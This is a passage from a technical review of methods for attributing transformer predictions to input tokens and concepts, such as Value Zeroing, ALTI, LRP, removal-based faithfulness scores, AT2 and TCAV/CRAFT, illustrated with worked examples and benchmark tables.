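The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP depends partly on the question. CP-LRP is a reasonable way to find out what information the heads moved, taking their attention weights as given. To learn which tokens determined those weights, an analyst has to pass relevance through the weights somehow, and AttnLRP is one of several imperfect ways to do it.

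### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids propagation rules by changing the model's computation and measuring the result. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vectors of one token to zero in all heads of a layer and recalculates the layer's output. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. The score for token j at position i is

Cᵢⱼ = distance between the normal output at i and the output at i without the values from j

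The distance is cosine distance, which measures a change in a vector's direction. The method compares outputs of the whole layer, so it includes the residual connection, layer normalisation and the feed-forward network. The paper argues against deleting the token's hidden state instead, because that would change the queries and keys, so the result would describe a different pattern of attention weights.

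The main test used sentences in which one word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" makes "do" correct rather than "does". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have used such words in most cases. Raw attention weights highlighted them less than random scores did. Vector lengths did better, but when the method also included the residual connection and layer normalisation, its scores suggested that BERT hardly used the crucial words. Value Zeroing, which also accounts for the feed-forward network, highlighted them in every layer.

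This result suggests that a small amount of context can matter a lot once the feed-forward network has processed it. BERT could therefore rely heavily on context even though Kobayashi and colleagues found that most of an attention block's output at a position came from what was already there.

Value Zeroing's scores are distances, which are never negative, so "not" and "good" would again look like reasons for the same verdict. The scores measure change in a hidden state, not in a particular logit, and an analyst still has to combine them across layers, which the paper does with rollout. Because the attention weights stay fixed, the method can't detect a token that matters by drawing attention away from others. It also has to rerun each layer for every token, which takes about as much compute as one forward pass per token.

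Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, compared attribution methods by calculating scores for two translation models and feeding the scores into the attention layers of a smaller model while it learned to translate. Scores that capture how words depend on each other should help the smaller model. Value Zeroing, raw attention and a method that multiplies a layer's gradients by its activations helped the most, and several other gradient methods helped less.

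This is a surprisingly good result for raw attention, but the test may favour it. The smaller model received the scores through its own attention layers, where a pattern that resembles attention is probably easiest to use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the scores another transformer could reproduce most accurately were also the most helpful. They also calculated the scores from the finished translation, so the scores could reveal part of the answer. The experiment measures how useful the scores are to another model more directly than how faithful they are to the original one.

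### Splitting each hidden state by token

Another family of methods splits the vectors themselves. Kobayashi and colleagues had measured the length of each vector that enters an attention block's output. Ferrando and colleagues' ALTI (2022) instead measures how close each of those vectors is to the whole output:

dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − yᵢⱼ‖₁

Here yᵢ is the block's output at position i, yᵢⱼ is the part that comes from position j, and the double bars with a 1 stand for the distance between them, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. A smaller distance means a larger share. Unlike a length, the distance depends on direction, so a long vector that points away from the output gets a small share. ALTI then combines the layers by rollout.

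The distance can still be misleading. In the three-token head, where the output is the single number 0.407, the distances are 0.767 for "not", 0.327 for "good" and 0.374 for the full stop. The full stop's contribution is about 22 times smaller than that of "good", but it seems almost as important because the contribution of "good" overshoots the total. Such an extreme case is less likely with real vectors, which have hundreds of entries. ALTI has still been useful in translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Dale and colleagues that used a version called ALTI+ to detect and reduce hallucinated translations.

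ALTI says how information mixes but doesn't explain a particular output. Its successor, ALTI-Logit, starts from the logit. Because the final hidden state is a running total, each attention block and each feed-forward network adds its own signed amount to the logit. ALTI-Logit divides the attention blocks' amounts among the input tokens but leaves the feed-forward networks' amounts undivided:

logit = Σ (amounts assigned to tokens) + Σ (amounts from feed-forward networks at the last position)

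(The equation ignores constant terms.) If a feed-forward network at the last position combines "not" and "good" into a signal for "negative", ALTI-Logit shows that the network contributed but not which words it used.

DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) carries the split through the feed-forward networks too. It represents each hidden state as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and keeps them separate all the way to the classifier. It holds the attention weights fixed, so the heads can process each vector separately. Activation functions are harder to split, because applying one to a sum is different from applying it to each part and adding the results. DecompX scales all the parts by the same factor. If an activation function turns 4 into 2, and the 4 consisted of 10 from one token and −6 from another, the parts become 5 and −3.

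This keeps the signs and lets vectors cancel across layers, unlike methods that take lengths or distances in every layer. But the common factor hides interactions. Without the −6, the activation function would have received 10 and might have applied a quite different factor.

### What the methods leave out and what they cost

The table compares how far each method takes the main parts of a transformer into account. Costs are for a text with n tokens.

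| Method | Value vectors | Negative effects | Feed-forward networks | Computation of the weights | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | no | no | no | no | 1 forward pass |
| Flow | no | no | no | no | 1 forward pass and a slow search |
| Gradient × relevance | yes | no | yes | partly | 1 forward pass, 2 backward |
| CP-LRP | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 forward pass, 1 backward |
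| AttnLRP | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 forward pass, 1 backward |
| Value Zeroing | yes | no | within a layer | no | n forward passes |
| ALTI | yes | no | no | no | 1 forward pass |
| ALTI-Logit | yes | yes | not traced to tokens | no | 2 forward passes |
| DecompX | yes | yes | approximately | no | 1 forward pass with n vectors per position |

A method that includes more parts of the model is not automatically more accurate, because each extra part requires another approximation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested several methods on 29,000 sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They used each method to explain the difference between the two verbs' logits and checked how highly it ranked the verb's subject. A method scores 1 if it always ranks the subject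 first, and each second place counts as a half.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP with fixed weights | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
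| Random scores | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. The architectures are similar, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. One possible clue is that, in their sample heatmaps, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to Llama's beginning-of-sequence token, a common attention sink.

The results also depend heavily on a few rules. Arras and colleagues prove that both kinds of LRP are equivalent to multiplying the input by a gradient, if the software treats certain quantities as constants when it calculates that gradient. On Llama-3.2-1B, the ordinary gradient scored 0.41, only slightly better than random. AttnLRP's changes to a handful of operations raised the score to 0.81.

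The test assumes that a model which picks the right verb form must have relied on the subject. That is likely in most sentences, but a model could sometimes infer from another word whether the verb should be singular or plural. Small errors in the reference answers also affect the scores. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit, which had the wrong word marked as the subject in some sentences, reported a score of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small, while Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 on the same model.

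### Use on current language models

Of these methods, relevance propagation has the most visible recent use on large language models. Achtibat and colleagues applied AttnLRP to LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and image models, and reported that it was more faithful than the alternatives they tested. The LXT software library, documented in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, supports LLaMA and other models, and also gives a relevance score for every neuron along the way. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, a model completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". When they switched off a neuron associated with cold and activated one associated with dry climates, the model wrote "Desert" instead.

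New architectures have usually required new rules. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by attaching rules to the basic operations that the software records during a forward pass. It then works backwards through that record, processing each operation after all the relevance from later operations has arrived.

Two papers that use relevance for tasks other than drawing heatmaps treat the softmax differently. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) argues that relevance can't pass through the softmax unchanged, because every attention weight depends on every score. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with models that learn new tasks one after another, passes relevance through the softmax unchanged. Both papers call their method relevance propagation, but their scores for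 the same model and text could differ considerably. Attribution graphs, which trace influence between learned features instead of tokens, usually hold the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does.

All of these methods need access to a model's internal numbers, so outsiders can apply them only to models whose developers publish the parameters. Even with full access, different methods can produce very different results. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, though not specifically on transformers. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

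## Testing attributions by removing parts of the input

When attribution methods disagree about a prediction, an analyst can remove parts of the input and see how the output changes. A token's removal effect is the original output minus the output without that token, so it is positive if the token was raising the output. Measuring it requires no assumptions about how relevance should pass through a layer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) goes further and defines tokens as influencing a generated text if removing them would substantially change how likely the model is to produce it.

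### Three rankings of the same three tokens

In "not good .", removing a token sets its attention weight to zero, and the other two weights grow until they sum to 1 again. Without the full stop, the weights on "not" and "good" rise from 0.090 and 0.245 to 0.269 and 0.731, and the output becomes 0.269 × (−4) + 0.731 × 3 = 1.117. The original output was 0.407, so the full stop's removal effect is 0.407 − 1.117 = −0.710.

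| Token | Attention weight | Contribution | Output without the token | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.090 | −0.360 | 0.843 | −0.436 |
| good | 0.245 | 0.734 | −0.433 | 0.840 |
| . | 0.665 | 0.033 | 1.117 | −0.710 |

The full stop ranks first by weight, last by size of contribution and second by size of removal effect. Each of the three columns ranks the tokens in a different order. Removing the full stop changes the output by more than 20 times its contribution, and in the opposite direction.

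This happens because the full stop acts as an attention sink, and removing it passes its large share of the weight to the two words. For a single head, the effect is

removal effect of token j = aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ) × (tⱼ − output)

where aⱼ is the token's weight and tⱼ is what it would add to the logit at a weight of 1. A contribution compares tⱼ with zero, while a removal effect compares it with the output. A token whose tⱼ happened to equal the output could make a large contribution and have no removal effect at all. The formula also shows why attention weights might still be useful. If two tokens have the same tⱼ, the one with more weight has the larger removal effect.

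The calculation blocks attention to the full stop but keeps the query computed at its position. Deleting the full stop from the text would remove that query too. In a deep model, deleting a token also changes the keys and values at later positions. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses the same rescaling of weights to estimate how parts of a model's written reasoning affect later parts, and ignores the changes in keys and values as an approximation.

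Another option is to keep all the attention weights as they were and remove only what the head reads from the token, as Value Zeroing does. In the example, the removal effects then equal the contributions. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, call this fixed routing. They use the term dynamic routing for when the model recomputes its attention for the altered input. Dynamic routing shows what the model would do without the token, while fixed routing shows what the token's content added, given the original attention weights. In the example, switching from fixed to dynamic routing moves the full stop from last place to second.

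Even the contributions of whole heads may not add up to the effect of removing those heads from a full model, because later components and the final normalisation can respond nonlinearly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by how much they add to the difference between two answers' logits, and therefore also tests the selected heads by intervention, both setting their outputs to zero and replacing those outputs with averages from contrasting inputs. The two tests can disagree, since other components may compensate for an output set to zero but not for a misleading replacement.

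### Turning removals into a score

To compare attribution methods, researchers need a single number for how well a method's scores predict removal effects. The top-k drop removes the k parts of the input with the highest scores:

top-k drop = log-probability of the original output − its log-probability without those k parts

A larger drop is better. Suppose we measure the drop in the logit instead of the log-probability, with k = 1. The full stop has the highest attention weight, and removing it gives a drop of −0.710, meaning the logit rises. The word "good" has the largest contribution, and removing it gives a drop of 0.840.

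Serrano and Smith's 2019 erasure test instead counts how many attention weights have to be set to zero before the model changes its decision. Suppose an output above 0 is a positive verdict. Erasing weights from largest to smallest removes the full stop first, which raises the output to 1.117, and then "good", which lowers it to −4, so the decision flips after two erasures. Starting with the largest contribution would flip it after one. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' summary of the findings, attention weights in trained classifiers did predict the effect of setting them to zero, but gradients predicted it better.

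Both tests look only at the top of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers the rest:

1. Remove random parts of the input, many times over, and record the probability of the original output each time.
2. For each shortened input, add up the attribution scores of the parts that are left. The sum is the method's prediction.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the recorded probabilities.

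The three-token text is short enough to try every version that keeps at least one token.

| Tokens kept | Output | Sum of weights | Sum of contributions | Sum of removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 3.000 | 0.245 | 0.734 | 0.840 |
| not good | 1.117 | 0.335 | 0.374 | 0.404 |
| good . | 0.843 | 0.910 | 0.767 | 0.130 |
| not good . | 0.407 | 1.000 | 0.407 | −0.306 |
| . | 0.050 | 0.665 | 0.033 | −0.710 |
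| not . | −0.433 | 0.755 | −0.327 | −1.146 |
| not | −4.000 | 0.090 | −0.360 | −0.436 |
| **LDS** | | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The attention weights are almost no use for predicting how the head responds when part of the input is removed. Contributions predict this much better, although they don't account for how the removal would change the weights.

### How existing methods compare

You et al. tested several methods on BERT in two ways. They correlated each method's scores with the effects of removing one token at a time. They also removed tokens cumulatively, from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two output curves. A good ranking produces a large gap, because the output should fall quickly when the important tokens are removed first and slowly when they are removed last. Integrated gradients, one of the methods in the table, adds up gradients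 along a path from a reference input to the real one.

| Scores | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDb, correlation | IMDb, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Single-removal effects | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Rollout's scores were nearly unrelated to the effects of removing one part of the input at a time. CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed, clearly matched those effects best on the short sentences of SST, but had hardly any advantage over AttnLRP on the long reviews of IMDb. When You and colleagues switched AttnLRP to CP-LRP's treatment of attention one layer at a time, switching the middle and later layers improved the match most.

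The bottom row is the most surprising because single-removal effects are the standard for the correlation columns, yet on IMDb they have less than half the gap of either kind of relevance propagation. A long review probably makes the same point several times, so removing one word changes little, even if removing all the words that make the point would change the prediction. The effect of removing one token is therefore a poor guide to the effect of removing many, and a method whose scores differ from single-removal effects isn't necessarily wrong.

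A method can also satisfy a formal requirement and still disagree with the effects of removing parts of the input. Integrated gradients gave identical explanations for You and colleagues' two digit classifiers, as a method should for models that compute the same function. But the correlation between those explanations and the removal effects was −0.37.

#### Decoder models

Huang and Chan tested attributions on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two decoder-only language models. They started from an earlier test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, instead of using a hard cut-off. A sufficiency score measures how closely the output matches the original when the test keeps the high-scoring words, and a comprehensiveness score measures how much the output changes when the test removes them.

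Huang and Chan found that the original test favors methods that give every word a high score. On IMDb, the test kept 80 words on average with random scores and 17 with raw attention. Random scores got a sufficiency of 0.132, against 0.052 for attention, only because the model received more of the text. They corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and calculated the area under the resulting curve.

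The table gives averages over five datasets, with one value for each of the two models. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention scores with gradients.

| Scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.493, 0.461 | 0.768, 0.507 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504, 0.467 | 0.878, 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504, 0.458 | 0.864, 0.499 |
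| Value Zeroing | 0.495, 0.463 | 0.766, 0.516 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487, 0.454 | 0.919, 0.520 |
| Random scores | 0.427, 0.365 | 0.779, 0.499 |

Raw attention does about as well on sufficiency as the methods meant to improve on it. Grad-ELLM has the best average comprehensiveness for both models, but the larger averages depend heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions, BoolQ, where scores run from 1.56 to 2.40. Without BoolQ, the average would be 0.57 for attention, 0.55 for Grad-ELLM and 0.50 for random scores.

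None of the methods does very well. Most beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all, or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention over all heads gives each head equal weight, but some heads are probably more informative than others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini is given a report of an American football game and states that Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of his three field goals. Two other heads attend mostly to unrelated parts of the report.

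Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), learns how much to rely on each head by removing parts of the input during training. The score for a source, which may be a token or a sentence, is

score = Σ over all heads h of θₕ × (attention that h gives to the source)

The method sums the attention over the source's tokens and averages it over the tokens of the generated text being explained. Each head has one coefficient θₕ, which is the same for every text.

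1. Take 2,000 example prompts and let the model generate a response to each.
2. For each example, remove every token of the context with probability 1/2, by masking it in all layers and heads. Do this 32 times.
3. Record the model's probability of producing the original response each time, and convert it to a logit.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as strongly as possible with these logits.

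All coefficients start equal, so before training the method is the same as averaging over heads. Training takes about 64,000 forward passes, but the method can then score a new text without removing any parts of it. Even if the attention weights have to be recomputed, scoring takes less than half as long as one forward pass.

The alternative to AT2 is to fit a separate linear model to each text by removing random parts of it, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with 32 to 256 removals per text. Training AT2 takes as much computation as explaining 2,000 texts with 32 removals each, or 250 texts with 256 each, so it saves computation only when explaining many outputs of the same model.

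They tested both approaches, along with averaged attention and gradients, by the top-5 drop and the LDS. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news articles (CNN DailyMail) and answered questions from documents (HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO). DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, answered questions about passages (DROP) and opinion questions (Global Opinions QA). For this model, the methods had to find the parts of the reasoning that led to the answer. They used 400 test examples from each dataset.

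AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and performed about as well as separate linear models fitted using many removals. Averaged attention did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions were nearly as good as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked for whole sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the input. Each HotpotQA question comes with several passages, but only two matter. Removing the passages that AT2 scored lowest improved the answers more than pruning by averaged attention or by separate models with 32 removals. This would be hard to explain if the scores were unrelated to what the model needs, though it doesn't prove that they are faithful.

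#### Images and human judgements

In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to models that reason about pictures. They grouped image patches into regions that look like objects or blocks of text, then learned one coefficient per attention head by removing random regions. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. The table gives their averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task.

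| Scores | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Pixel gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The learned coefficients and the plain average use the same attention weights, so the rise from 0.40 to 0.72 comes from calibrating those weights against removals. The other three models in the study gave almost the same result, with an LDS of 0.40 or 0.41 for averaged attention and 0.70 for learned coefficients.

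Random scores have an LDS of 0.31 rather than 0, probably because they are never negative. Keeping more of the image then always raises the predicted output, and it usually raises the real output too. If so, averaged attention is only slightly better than counting how much of the image is left.

The coefficients depend more on the type of task than they did in the tests on text. Coefficients learned only from mathematics problems had an LDS of 0.72 on mathematics but 0.54 on documents, and only coefficients learned from a mixture of tasks worked well on every type.

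*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a small network on attention weights, but teaches it to pick out the words that people mark as reasons for a label. For two of the three datasets, a language model wrote the training annotations, while people annotated the test sets. On a task about ungrammatical sentences, the network reached an F1 score of 0.468 after training only on the other two tasks. The best of 13 other methods scored 0.356. Because the target is human judgement, this is evidence of plausibility. The network would learn to highlight the same words for a model that reached the right label for a strange reason, as long as that model's attention patterns were similar.

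#### What the learned coefficients do and don't show

The results on text and images suggest that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removing parts of the input, but an analyst has to measure removals first to find out which heads matter. Without those measurements, the analyst can't tell whether averaged attention works for a particular model.

The method also depends on having many heads to choose from. With only the head in the three-token example, AT2 could only multiply all three weights by the same number. The full stop would rank first if that number were positive and "not" would rank first if it were negative, so "good" could never rank first. In a large model, AT2 can rely on heads whose weights happen to track removal effects and ignore the others.

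One coefficient per head also describes what the head usually does, so it will be wrong for a text on which the head behaves unusually. Finally, these studies train and test on the same type of removal. A high LDS means that the scores predict the effect of masking tokens, which is only as informative about the model's reasoning as masking is.

### A negative result from biology

Biologists have hoped to use attention weights to find out which genes regulate which others. Models such as scGPT and Geneformer learn from the gene activity of millions of single cells, with genes as tokens. If such a model attends strongly from one gene to another, one of them may control the other. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea against laboratory experiments that reduced the activity of one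 gene at a time and recorded which other genes' activity changed.

The measure was AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed gets a higher score than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. Geneformer's attention weights had an AUROC of 0.704, and the correlation between the two genes' activity had 0.703. How much a gene's activity varied from cell to cell had an AUROC of 0.881, even though it needs no model and ignores the other gene.

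Kendiukhov then tested whether attention adds anything to such simple features. A regression on three of them scored 0.895, and adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. The data covered 559,720 pairs of genes, enough to detect improvements far too small to matter. Harder tests and more flexible models gave the same result. In another cell type, attention clearly beat correlation (0.748 compared with 0.658) but still scored well below the simple features.

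Removing heads from Geneformer did not support the idea that its attention weights explain what it does. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links, then switched off the top 5, 10, 20 and 50. None of these removals significantly lowered the AUROC, whereas switching off 20 random heads lowered it slightly, to 0.697.

This is strong evidence against reading gene regulation off attention weights, but Kendiukhov tested predictions of how real cells change, whereas AT2 predicts how the model's own output changes. Heads can affect the model's output without helping to predict what happens in cells. Switching off the "regulatory" heads changed Geneformer's logits 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads, yet made no difference to the predictions about cells. The regression also used a single attention score per pair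 of genes, so a learned combination of heads might still do better.

### Objections to removal as a standard

The most common objection is that a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The change in the model's output could then reflect the oddness of the input more than the importance of the missing word. Deleting "not" from "not good ." leaves an ordinary phrase, but masking half the tokens of a news article, as AT2's training does, leaves something no one would write. You et al. list this as a limitation of their own results. Huang and Chan don't solve the problem with their random removals, which replace word vectors with zeros, and they concede that the altered vectors may differ from those of natural text.

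Researchers can reduce the problem by replacing a word with a plausible alternative, or by training the model to handle missing tokens. However, replacing "good" with "bad" measures how the model's output differs between those two words, whereas masking "good" compares the word with a gap. Important conclusions are therefore worth checking with more than one kind of removal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues largely avoid this objection by making removal part of their definition of influence. Under that definition, a measured removal effect can't be wrong, because it is the quantity they set out to find. But it may not answer a reader's question. Someone who asks why a model rejected a loan application usually wants to know what the model did with the complete application, not what it would have done with half the fields blank.

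Mihaila adds that models often have redundant paths, so one component can make up for the loss of another, and that validating explanations by removal is circular without independent knowledge of the right answer. Mihaila concludes that agreement with human judgement is a better standard where a lot is at stake. That conclusion doesn't follow. These problems make removal tests noisy, but people can agree with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg's judge needs protection from exactly that kind of explanation.

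### What a list of scores cannot express

Most attribution methods give each token a single score and assume that the scores add up. This assumption fails for the three-token head, even with perfect measurements. Adding the full stop to "good" lowers the output from 3 to 0.843, so the full stop would need a negative score, but adding it to "not" raises the output from −4 to −0.433, so it would need a positive one. No three scores can therefore rank all seven versions of the text correctly, and no additive method can reach an LDS of 1, even though the example has only one head and nothing after it.

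A linear model can't match all seven outputs exactly, and fitting one gives the full stop a score of 0.36. This score fairly summarises the full stop's average effect over the shortened texts, but removing the full stop from the original text has an effect of −0.710.

Multiplication causes a similar difficulty. In an example from You and colleagues, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, setting any one of the numbers to zero makes the result zero, so each has a removal effect of 24 and the three effects add up to 72. Dividing 24 among the numbers makes the scores add up to the result but hides the fact that each number was necessary. Redundancy has the opposite effect. If either of two sentences is enough for the verdict, removing one sentence at a time gives both a score of zero.

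You and colleagues also cite a formal result from their related work that no method that scores individual features can be faithful for polynomial functions (sums of products such as the one above) when the inputs are correlated. Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the tokens, and words in a text are strongly correlated, so there is good reason to expect the same problem in transformers. The theorem doesn't establish how large the errors are for a typical text.

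Interactions between parts of the input may often be small enough for a linear model to work. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that linearity may seem like a strong assumption, but cite earlier work in which linear models predicted the effects of removal well. The evidence from images is more mixed. Kang and colleagues' predictions explained 65% of the variation in the effects of removing regions, which is enough to help find the regions that matter. Replacing their linear formula with a small neural network did not improve accuracy, so the attention weights may lack the information needed to predict the rest.

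Another reply is to score groups of tokens, as the formal result suggests. "Not good" could then have its own score, separate from those of "not" and "good". Choosing the groups is difficult. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and measuring them all would take about that many forward passes. Scoring whole sentences, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues sometimes do, keeps the number manageable and captures interactions within a sentence, but doesn't show which words were responsible.

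## How a prediction is attributed to concepts

Even a perfectly accurate input attribution would only locate the evidence. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) says that attribution maps indicate where a model attends but not what it perceives. If a heatmap of a bird photograph highlights the beak, the classifier may have used the beak's yellow colour or its curved shape, or an earlier layer may have recognised the species and stored that information at the beak's position. All of these would produce the same heatmap.

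Some concepts are not confined to one part of the input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that estimates from a picture whether someone is a doctor. Information about the person's gender may be spread over the whole picture, so highlighted pixels would not show whether gender affected the estimate. In a text, concepts such as joy and surprise need not belong to any one token either. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* that people understand such concepts more easily than single tokens.

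To score a concept, a method must first find or build a variable inside the model that represents it. The main methods differ in how they do this.

### Testing a direction

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). In this method, an analyst defines a concept, such as "yellow beak", by collecting examples of it after the model has finished training.

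1. Collect images that show yellow beaks and other images that don't.
2. Run both sets through the model and record the hidden states at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the yellow beaks.
4. For an image that the model assigns to a class, calculate S = gradient · v, where the gradient is that of the class's logit with respect to the hidden state. S is positive if a small step towards "yellow beak" raises the logit.
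5. Average S over all images that the model assigns to the class, and test whether the average differs from what random images would give.

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The average in step 5 is the version in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against such methods. The comparison with random images is necessary because any two sets of images, even meaningless ones, produce a vector and a value of S.

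TCAV shows more directly whether a concept matters for a class, such as yellow beaks for "blackbird", than whether it matters for one photograph. Like other gradient methods, it describes only the effect of very small changes. A more basic weakness is that v captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples. If most of the yellow-beaked birds are sitting on branches, v will partly represent branches.

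Elisha and colleagues try to reduce this problem by separating the concept from the rest of the image. Their method lists likely attributes for each class, finds them with a segmentation model, and subtracts the average hidden state of other segments from the average for segments that contain the concept. They cite earlier work that found this difference of averages less sensitive to the choice of examples than a linear classifier. To produce a heatmap, they multiply a map of where the concept appears by relevance scores from layer-wise relevance propagation.

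They then weight each concept by how much the class's probability falls when they blank out the region where the concept appears. This brings back the original problem, because blanking out a beak removes both its colour and its shape. "Yellow beak" and "curved beak" would get about the same weight if their maps covered the same pixels, whichever the classifier used. The heatmaps also work only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, Elisha and colleagues provide only class-level explanations, because the hidden state at a patch's position may not correspond to that patch.

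### Finding concepts by factorising hidden states

With TCAV, analysts can only test concepts they think of. CRAFT instead extracts concepts from the hidden states. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, CRAFT first splits the network into two parts, g and h, so that the output is h(g(x)). The hidden states g(x) must be non-negative, as they are after common activation functions such as ReLU.

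If A is a table with one row of hidden-state values per image or image region, non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it as

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction that serves as a concept, and the matching column of U gives how strongly that concept is present in each row. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so concepts can only add to a hidden state. To score a concept, an analyst changes its strength in U, rebuilds the hidden state and passes it through h to see how the output changes. CRAFT can also split a concept into sub-concepts and draw a map of where each one appears.

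*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that a classifier had labelled "shovel". The paper interpreted the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and "ski pants". Pictures of shovels often contain dirt, and people who clear snow often wear ski pants, so the mistake makes sense. A heatmap could at best have highlighted the ground and the astronaut's legs.

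The researchers chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" for two columns of numbers. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) object in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* that such a column can highlight the body of a guitar in one image and its fretboard in another. Their method, LAD, starts with the names. A language model proposes 25 visible attributes for each class, and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, scores how well each attribute matches each part of the image. LAD uses these scores as U and learns only W.

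LAD was compared with three factorisation methods on two convolutional classifiers. Insertion measures how well adding the top concepts restores the prediction, and deletion measures how much removing them degrades it. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | Places365, insertion | Places365, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
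| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

Named concepts can therefore predict the effects of interventions about as well as unnamed ones. But the names are less reliable than the design suggests. For a new image, LAD discards the CLIP scores and calculates the strengths that best rebuild the hidden state from W, so "pointy ears" can be active where there are no pointy ears. The percentage LAD displays beside each concept is the concept's share of the reconstructed hidden state. Like the vector lengths Kobayashi and colleagues measured, this percentage has no sign and does not depend on the output.

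### Predicting the concepts first

Concept bottleneck models make the concepts part of the computation. One part of the network, g, predicts a score for each named concept, and another part, f, predicts the label from those scores:

input x → concepts c = g(x) → label y = f(c)

Training penalises errors in predicting the concepts as well as the label, so it usually requires people to annotate the concepts in each example. In return, an analyst can correct a wrong concept score by hand and see how the predicted label changes.

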